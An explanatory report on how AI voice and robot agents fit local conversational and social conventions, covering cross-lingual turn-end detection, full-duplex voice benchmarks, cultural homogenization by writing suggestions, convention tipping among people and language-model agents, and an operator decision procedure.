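People use falling pitch, drawn-out final syllables and complete sentences to tell when a turn is ending, rather than waiting for silence, and often have an answer ready. Voice activity projection, the method that Inoue and colleagues used, trains a network to do something similar by predicting from both speakers' audio which of them will be talking during the next two seconds. Those two seconds are divided into four intervals, and each speaker can be talking or silent in each interval, which gives 2⁸ = 256 possible patterns. Adding up the patterns' probabilities shows who is likely to speak next. A pattern with a brief burst of speech followed by silence suggests a backchannel, a short listener response such as "mm-hm".

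Inoue and colleagues trained one network each on English, Mandarin and Japanese, and a fourth on all three. At each silence, each network had to predict whether the same person would continue speaking. The table gives balanced accuracy, on which random guessing would score 50 per cent.

| Trained on | English test | Mandarin test | Japanese test |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 79.6% | 68.6% | 59.4% |
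| Mandarin | 65.3% | 84.5% | 59.7% |
| Japanese | 64.5% | 67.9% | 74.2% |
| All three | 77.2% | 84.6% | 76.5% |

Each network trained on one language did much worse in the others, while the network trained on all three did about as well as the single-language networks did in their own. But the recordings differed in setting as well as language. The English and Mandarin ones were telephone conversations, whereas the Japanese ones were travel consultations by video, with fixed customer and agent roles. The Japanese speakers also paused longer in mid-turn, perhaps because of the setting.

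A newer study, *Towards Multilingual End-of-Turn Detection using Frozen Speech Encoders* (Sharon, Hacioglu and Stolcke, 2026), removed that difference and found a much smaller loss. It used telephone calls from a single collection in English, Spanish, German, Mandarin and Japanese, and trained only a small classifier on top of a large, unchanged network that had already learned from speech in many languages. The probability that the classifier scored a moment at the end of a turn higher than a moment in mid-speech averaged 0.888 in the language of training and only 0.017 less in the others. Mandarin, which uses pitch to distinguish words, was no harder than the rest. A few hours of local recordings removed nearly all of the remaining loss.

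The decision threshold also carried over to other languages. The team set it in one language so that the detector would fire too early in 5 per cent of cases, and in the others the rate stayed between 3.5 and 6.5 per cent. It applies to the classifier's score rather than to the length of a silence, which is probably why it transfers better.

However, the detector fired on only 66 to 82 per cent of turns. A working agent would need a fallback for the rest, and a silence timeout would bring back the problem with groups A and B. The test also excluded turns that ended in overlapping speech, about 40 per cent of turn endings in English and 55 per cent in Japanese, so the result applies better to orderly handovers than to lively conversation.

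### Systems that listen while they speak

Newer voice systems, called full-duplex, keep listening while they talk, so they can stop when someone interrupts and carry on when the listener merely says "yes". *M3-DuplexBench* (Fukuda, Ando and colleagues, 2026) tested such systems in English and Japanese. The middle columns of the table show how often each system began to speak when the user had finished and when the user had only paused. The last column shows the average time the system took to fall silent after a listener response such as "yes", which should ideally be long, and after a real interruption, which should be short.

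| System | At turn ends | At pauses | Stops after response / interruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moshi-RL (English) | 95.8% | 25.5% | 1.3 s / 1.1 s |
| PersonaPlex (English) | 89.2% | 33.3% | 4.1 s / 2.1 s |
| LLM-jp-Moshi (Japanese) | 84.0% | 69.1% | 3.1 s / 2.7 s |
| J-Moshi (Japanese) | 31.5% | 22.8% | 2.5 s / 2.4 s |

LLM-jp-Moshi talks over people who are still thinking, while J-Moshi often fails to answer. Neither separates pauses from turn ends nearly as well as the English systems do. The Japanese language can't be the whole explanation, because the two models behave so differently. They were trained on different recordings, and the Japanese and English test conversations also came from different collections. The kind of conversation also affects how often J-Moshi answers, since it answered 77.9 per cent of the time when users asked it factual questions.

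Of the four systems, only PersonaPlex clearly distinguishes a listener's "mm-hm" from an interruption. Inoue and colleagues cite research in which Japanese speakers gave such responses most often, followed by English speakers and then Chinese speakers. A system that stops at every sound would therefore be most disruptive in Japanese, because it would break off more often even if it reacted to each sound in the same way.

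Soltani and Boulianne (2026), in *From Metrics to Natural Dialogue*, played French conversations to English-language systems. PersonaPlex took its turn in 94 per cent of the English cases and about 80 per cent of the French ones. The score for its answers to interruptions fell from 4.7 in English to about 0.15 in French on a five-point scale, as expected, since it answers French speakers in English. In the Canadian recordings, it gave listener responses about as often as people did, but its timing matched the original conversations less well, a difference that counting responses alone would have missed.

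They also scored conversations between people, who did not score best on every measure. In the Canadian calls, for example, people took 1.6 seconds to respond to an interruption, while PersonaPlex took 0.3. A developer who minimises delay may therefore produce an agent that responds faster than anyone in the host population. Comparing scores across tests is also risky, because *TurnBench* (2026) found that existing tests define listener responses and interruptions differently.

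### A test with local judges

A hotel that wants its English-trained booking agent to take calls from Persian speakers should record whole calls in which callers change their minds, pause to look up a date, and offer thanks or compliments. It should also send some calls to human staff to see how local people handle the same situations.

The hotel should test wording and timing separately. To test wording, judges can compare the agent's current replies with adapted ones, spoken in the same voice after the same delay. To test timing, the hotel can change only the delay and keep the words the same. The test report should list interruptions and waiting times for each caller.

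The judges should be Persian speakers of different ages and regions, and the hotel should keep those who disagree with the rest. *Designing LLMs for cultural sensitivity* (2025) has questions they could use, originally written for emails in English and Japanese. Judges rate on a seven-point scale whether the level of politeness, directness and formality suits the situation. The hotel should also ask them whether the same words would be acceptable from a person but odd from a machine, and what they would have said instead.

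The report should show how many judges gave each rating, because an average can hide disagreement. A reply that all 20 judges rate 4 out of 7 is passable to all of them, but a reply that ten judges rate 1 and ten rate 7 has the same average and may offend half the callers.

Raw agreement can mislead too. Suppose two judges each accept 80 of 100 replies and give the same verdict on 80. By chance alone they would agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68 per cent. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure, corrects for this:

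(0.80 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68) = 0.375.

When Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale had two people label the values in the same answers, the kappa between them was 0.49, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Between a person and a language model it was 0.55, but one of the human labellers had seen the model's labels beforehand. Local judges should therefore finish their ratings before they see any from a model. A model can then take over routine checks if it agrees with the judges about as well as they agree with one another, and if its errors don't fall mainly on one group of callers.

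Low agreement among judges may reflect real differences in convention rather than carelessness. If older callers want the agent to decline thanks modestly and younger ones find that absurd, the hotel has two host populations, and the agent needs a different manner for each. If the disagreement doesn't divide by age or some other group, the agent will have to adapt to each caller. *Multi-Party Backchannel Prediction* (2026) cites an experiment in which fourteen people listened to the same speaker and differed in both how often and how they responded.

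## Effects on the host population, and who should adapt

Local judges measure an agent against people's habits at the time of the test. After launch, people may copy the agent, work around it or take advantage of it, making the test results out of date.

### Writers who drifted towards American style

Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, asked 60 people in India and 58 in the United States to write four short texts in English: one about a favourite food, one about a public figure, one about a festival or holiday, and an email asking a boss for two weeks' leave. Of these participants, 53 wrote unaided, and the other 65 saw suggestions of up to ten words from GPT-4o as they typed. The first food the model suggested to Indian writers was always pizza or sushi, and the first festival was always Christmas,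 although the researchers had not asked it for American suggestions.

On a standard measure of text similarity, where 1 is the closest possible match, Indian and American texts on the same topic averaged 0.48 without suggestions and 0.54 with them. To find out which group's writing had become more like the other's, the team compared assisted Indian texts with unaided American ones, then unaided Indian texts with assisted American ones. Similarity rose in both comparisons, but by nearly twice as much when the Indian writers had the suggestions (0.22 standard deviations against 0.12).

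The emails changed most. A program trained to tell the two countries' emails apart was right 82.9 per cent of the time without suggestions and 60 per cent with them. Of the 65 assisted writers, 36 were Indian, so always guessing "India" would score 55 per cent. The suggestions therefore removed most of what distinguished the two groups' emails, which did not mention national dishes or festivals. Errors fell by similar amounts in both groups, so corrected grammar does not explain the convergence.

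The Indian participants accepted 25 per cent of the suggestions they saw, compared with 19 per cent for the Americans, and both groups finished about a third faster than unaided writers. But each accepted suggestion sped up the Indian writers less, and they edited suggestions in slightly more of their texts than the Americans did.

The statistical tests treat thousands of pairs of texts as independent although only 118 people wrote them, so the results are less certain than they look. The experiment also lasted only one session, so it can't show whether the writers would keep the new style after switching the suggestions off.

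### Taking advantage of a cooperative machine

People may also apply different norms to a machine than to each other. *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (Karpus, Shirai and colleagues, 2025) compared 600 people in Japan with 604 in the United States, whose choices came from an earlier study. Many of them played a trust game. The first player can end the game, which gives both players 30 points, or trust the second player, who then chooses either 70 points each or 100 for themselves and none for the first player. The table shows how often second players returned the first player's trust.

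| First player | Japan | United States |
|---|---|---|
| A person | 66% | 75% |
| An AI | 56% | 34% |

A machine that always trusts would average 0.56 × 70 = 39 points in Japan and 0.34 × 70 = 24 in the United States. Ending the game guarantees 30, so always trusting is the better policy only in Japan. Americans returned a person's trust slightly more often than the Japanese did, so they were not unusually selfish. People who had exploited an AI rated their guilt at 2.5 in Japan and 0.7 in the United States, on a scale from 0 to 6.

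The ten-point gap in Japan between people and AI was not statistically significant, but the groups were too small to rule out a real difference. Karpus and colleagues collected the Japanese data in 2021, before most people had used a chatbot, and attitudes may have changed since. Still, a developer should expect some road users to push in front of a self-driving car because they know it will stop. The developer should not assume that drivers in different countries will do this equally often.

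### How a minority can overturn a convention

A convention can change when enough people change their behaviour. The critical mass is the share of a population that must commit to a new convention before everyone else follows.

The corridor shows why this share can be well below half. Suppose 25 per cent of people always keep left, while the rest start out keeping right but follow whichever side most of the last five people they met used. The chance that at least three of those five kept left is about 10 per cent at first, so some people switch, and the share keeping left rises to 33 per cent. That makes further switching more likely, and the share rises to 40, 49, 61 and then 78 per cent. If only 15 per cent always keep left, the share stalls at about 20 per cent. The threshold for the always-left group in this model is just under 17 per cent. It rises to about 22 per cent if people go by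 their last nine encounters, because left-keepers are less likely to be a majority of nine encounters than of five.

In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) found that a large enough minority can overturn a convention among human participants. According to the Annenberg School for Communication's *Research Finds Tipping Point for Large-Scale Social Change*, ten groups of 20 people earned money for agreeing on a linguistic norm, and then the researchers' confederates pushed for a different one. The convention gave way when the confederates made up roughly a quarter of the group.

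The share of people needed to change a convention can be well above or below a quarter. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) cites estimates of 30 to 40 per cent for gender conventions in corporate leadership, and cases where as few as 0.3 per cent of people set off a change in language or behaviour.

### Conventions among language models

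Flint Ashery and colleagues ran a similar experiment with copies of a language model. In each round, two of 24 agents each picked one of ten letters, gaining 100 points if they matched and losing 50 if they didn't. Each agent had a record of its last five rounds but no information that it belonged to a larger group. With each of the four models tested, the whole group settled on a single letter, in three cases within about 15 rounds per agent.

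Some letters became the convention more often than others, even when an agent with no history showed no preference. When the only choices were Q and M, one Llama model started with M 50.8 per cent of the time, which is consistent with chance. The bias appeared after two failed rounds. An agent that had played M against Q and then Q against M chose M next 84.8 per cent of the time. With the letters reversed, it chose Q only 45.1 per cent of the time. Testing one agent alone would not reveal which convention a group of copies will favour.

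The critical mass also depended on the letter and the model, ranging from 2 per cent (one agent in a group of 48) to 67 per cent. One model's groups abandoned the weaker letter even without any committed agents.

In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (August 2026), Bin Tareaf ran the game with twelve small models that anyone can download and tested eleven of them for tipping. He added committed minorities of 10 to 40 per cent and recorded the smallest minority that overturned the convention in at least half of the runs.

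| Committed share needed | Models |
|---|---|
| 20% | Qwen3-32B, Qwen2.5-14B |
| 30% | Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-4B |
| 40% | Qwen3-14B, Qwen2.5-7B, Phi-3 mini |
| More than 40%, if any | Gemma 2 9B, Mistral 7B |
| No convention formed | Qwen1.5-7B, Llama 3.1 8B |

None of these figures falls in the human range, which Bin Tareaf puts at 21 to 25 per cent. The true thresholds could be somewhat lower than the table shows, since he tested only certain shares. Model size also doesn't predict the threshold, since within the Qwen3 family the largest model tips most easily and the second largest least easily.

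### Do the models only repeat what they have read?

*Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage* (Barrie and Törnberg, 2025) argues that the models in the letter game simply reproduce conventions from their training data. Barrie and Törnberg gave a model the instructions and asked it what the setup resembled, what to do after a success and how the game would end. It named a coordination game, recommended repeating the successful choice and predicted rapid agreement. A model that can give these answers could be reproducing a familiar result. They also consider it trivial that an agent keeps using a word that has just worked.

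In their *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli answer that this knowledge would not produce agreement across a group. If one pair settles on Q and another on M, and all four agents stick with what worked, the group stays divided. When the researchers asked the models how many players there were, every answer described a game against a single opponent. They add that a memorised outcome can't explain why a committed minority succeeds, or why one model's groups dropped a convention unprompted.

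The reply makes a memorised script for the whole group unlikely. Training may still play a part, since the models may have learned from it to copy a partner after a failure, or to prefer certain letters. Bin Tareaf's results suggest that such preferences matter a good deal. When he first showed every agent the same list of names in the same order, agents in five models agreed from the first round, always on the first name in the list. When he gave each agent its own shuffled list, they needed 75 to 129 rounds to reach a stable convention, but still ended up with the same name as before. So these agents had to work out an agreement, guided by a shared preference. Flint Ashery and colleagues had shuffled their lists from the start.

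The source of a shared preference matters little to the hosts of real agents, because copies of one model will push them in the same direction regardless.

### One misplaced agent and a fleet

If a building has 100 staff who keep right and each passes 20 colleagues a day, a single keep-left robot that makes 200 passes a day meets each person twice. It accounts for 2 of each person's 22 daily encounters, or 9 per cent. In the model with a memory of five encounters, that is too little to change the convention. Five such robots account for 10 encounters in 30, or 33 per cent, which is enough to overturn it. These robots make up less than 5 per cent of everyone moving around the building, so an operator who counts robots instead of encounters will underestimate their influence.

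The robots have this effect because they all run the same policy. If they came from separate training runs and half kept left, their influence would largely cancel out. A software update can also change the behaviour of a whole fleet overnight, which rarely happens in a human population.

*Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping and Convergence* (Shymanski, Springer and Sen, 2026) reports simulations in which fewer committed agents were needed to overturn a convention when those agents moved among stationary neighbours. In many versions, they always succeeded given enough time. This is partly due to the model's design, in which committed agents never give up and no one is equally committed to the old convention.

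Some host populations would split rather than switch as a whole. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2026), in *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus*, placed 16 language-model agents in networks of different shapes. More competing conventions survived in networks with tight clusters than in networks where everyone was only a few links apart. In the clustered networks, a longer memory made the agents settle sooner, but on different conventions. A hospital whose wards have little contact might likewise end up with some wards that adopt the robots' conventions and others that don't.

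There are good reasons not to apply thresholds from artificial populations to people:

- The models react to details that carry no information. Listing two actions in the opposite order cut one model's cooperation by 58 percentage points in another of Bin Tareaf's games, and presenting an agent's description as a table stopped another model from forming conventions.
- They respond differently to sanctions. The option to punish others raises contributions to a shared fund in human experiments, but it lowered final contributions in four of the nine models that Bin Tareaf could compare.
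- Nobody is attached to a letter. People may have years of habit behind a greeting, or face disapproval if they change it. This is also a reason for caution about the human experiment, where the norm was only as old as the game.
- People can keep one convention for machines and another for each other. The Americans in the trust game treated the two very differently, and staff might keep left for robots while still keeping right for colleagues.

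The corridor model also does not include this last possibility. It shows how a fleet could overturn a convention, but finding out whether a fleet is doing so requires watching how people behave with one another.

### Four answers to who should adapt

One argument for making the agent conform is that the hosts were there first and often had no say in its arrival. Their habits also fit together, so a person who changes for the robot's sake may collide with a colleague. Changing the agent takes one software update, while changing the hosts means retraining everyone, including one-time visitors. But conforming also preserves bad conventions. As the simulated berry growers showed, a group can enforce a rule that none of its members would have chosen. Similarly, a self-driving car in London should not copy the drivers who ignore waiting pedestrians.

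A newcomer can sometimes do better by leading. People may keep a poor convention only because nobody gains by being the first to abandon it, and an agent can go first because a few failed encounters do it little harm. ConventionPlay showed that programs can learn to try a better convention and give up if their partner doesn't follow. Whether the attempt is worthwhile depends on how many rounds are left. Suppose a pair loses 6 points over three rounds of trying, then gains half a point per round if the partner follows. With 17 rounds to go, the possible gain is 8.5 points, so the attempt is worthwhile only if the partner is at least 71 per cent likely to follow. With fewer than 12 to go, the pair ends up worse off even if the partner is certain to follow. An operator also has to ask who decides what "better" means. Flint Ashery and colleagues point out that tipping points could help with problems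 such as antibiotic resistance, but could also serve social control.

Another view is that the agent need not adapt at all, as long as it is predictable. People manage around trams, which don't step aside for anyone, because they know where the trams will go. An agent that keeps revising its behaviour can be harder to live with, because people are trying to learn its habits while it changes them. Overcooked players learned to work around a rigid partner. But people then have to do all the adapting, even if they are only visiting once.

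*Coordination and Culture* (Carvalho, 2010) helps explain why rigidity is tempting. It describes two friends who want to meet at a bar, a café or a church. One is an atheist who won't enter the church, and the other is a teetotaller who won't enter the bar. If only one of them had such a rule, the other would have to work around it, so a group with strict rules can make outsiders conform. When both have rules, they can still meet at the café. But if each prefers a place the other won't enter, they may keep going to different places and never meet. Two rigid fleets of AI agents from different companies could fail to coordinate in the same way.

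Negotiation suits cases where the possible conventions divide the gains unequally. Stastny, Riché and colleagues (2021), in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, study agents that all want to cooperate but follow different principles of fairness. Suppose two companies' robots share a lift. Plan X is worth 4 to the first company and 1 to the second, plan Y is worth 2 to each, and both companies get nothing if their robots follow different plans. Maximising the total payoff favours X, by 5 to 4. Maximising the worse-off company's payoff favours Y, by 2 to 1. Maximising the product of the two payoffs favours tossing a coin between the plans, because this gives average payoffs of 3 and 1.5 and a product of 4.5, while either plan alone gives a product of 4. Each principle is defensible, but robots that follow different ones will fail to coordinate, and both companies will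 get nothing.

In Stastny and colleagues' experiments, separately trained agents lost a little when they shared a principle and a lot when they didn't. The team then built agents that accept several principles and switch when a partner seems to be following a different one. These agents check for an honest disagreement before punishing a partner for cheating. In the simpler of the two games, coordination failed only between agents with no principle in common.

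A flexible robot that accepts X or Y will always end up with Y if its partner accepts only Y. This gives each company a reason to build an inflexible robot, but two inflexible robots may get nothing. The experiments also gave each agent full knowledge of what its partner wanted, which people rarely reveal. Companies and hosts would therefore do better to bargain before launch than to leave the choice to the robots.

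Both sides can also adapt. In *Shaping Shared Languages* (Kouwenhoven, Peeperkorn and colleagues, 2025), pairs of people, pairs of language models and mixed pairs developed artificial vocabularies, and workable shared vocabularies emerged.

### When the hosts are a majority and a minority

Conforming to the hosts usually means conforming to the majority of them. In a workplace where 90 people follow one convention and 10 follow another, each member of the minority has 90 colleagues who do things differently, while each member of the majority has 10. If everyone meets everyone equally often, each person in the minority faces nine times as many mismatches. Every robot that follows the majority's convention adds to the mismatches the minority faces.

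A convention that suits the majority can still be a substantial burden on many people. In the Tokyo museum, a robot that always kept left would get in the way of nearly four in ten visitors. Similarly, in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment with a tool used across countries, the writers furthest from the model's defaults changed their style more and gained less from each suggestion. The majority convention may still be the best choice, but the operator should consider the burden on everyone else and let the agent make exceptions for people it can recognise.

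### A decision procedure

None of the four answers is right everywhere. An operator can choose between them by asking four questions in order.

1. **Could a mismatch injure someone?** If so, the agent should follow the local convention from the first day. Where the local habit is itself dangerous or illegal, the agent should act safely but expect others to follow the habit.
2. **Could the hosts go back?** In the corridor model, if the operator removes the robots before the convention tips, people return to keeping right. If it removes them afterwards, people go on keeping left, because everyone else does. Anything that might pass a tipping point therefore needs a small trial at one site, with a limit on the robots' share of encounters. Because thresholds vary so much, the operator can't treat any fixed share, such as 20 per cent, as safe.
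3. **Who gains and who loses?** If every group gains, the agent can try to lead. If some gain much more than others, they should negotiate, perhaps by taking turns or compensating those who lose. If only the operator gains, the agent should conform.
4. **Did the people who bear the cost agree?** Staff can vote on a change, but passers-by can't. Where the operator can't ask them, the agent should conform, or do something that works under either convention, such as stopping by the wall.

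A hospital might want its robots to keep left because the lifts are on that side. Patients on crutches could fall if a robot blocks them, so in shared corridors the robots should keep right like everyone else. In a service corridor that only staff use, the hospital could propose keeping left, try it for a month and let the staff decide. A writing assistant raises few safety problems, but a gradual change in users' style is hard to notice and may be hard to undo. The assistant should start from the way each user already writes, and offer an American version to those who ask for one.

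### What to monitor after launch

An operator needs measurements from before the launch, and from similar places without the agent, to separate its effects from other changes. Official advice to pedestrians, for instance, might change at the same time. After launch, it should track:

- how people behave with one another when no agent is near, which is the clearest sign that a convention is changing;
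- the agents' share of all encounters, for each ward, floor or street separately;
- delays, complaints and near misses for regular users, visitors and minority groups, including people who have begun to avoid the place;
- how often people exploit the agent, for example by stepping in front of it, and whether this grows;
- for writing tools, what users write with suggestions switched off, and how often each group edits or deletes a suggestion it has accepted;
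- the date and content of every software update, which should reach a few sites before the rest.

The operator should decide in advance what result would make it stop. For example, if the share of staff who keep right when passing one another falls from 90 to 80 per cent at the trial site but not elsewhere, the operator could withdraw half the robots and see whether the old habit returns. If it waits until a majority has switched, withdrawing the robots may change nothing.
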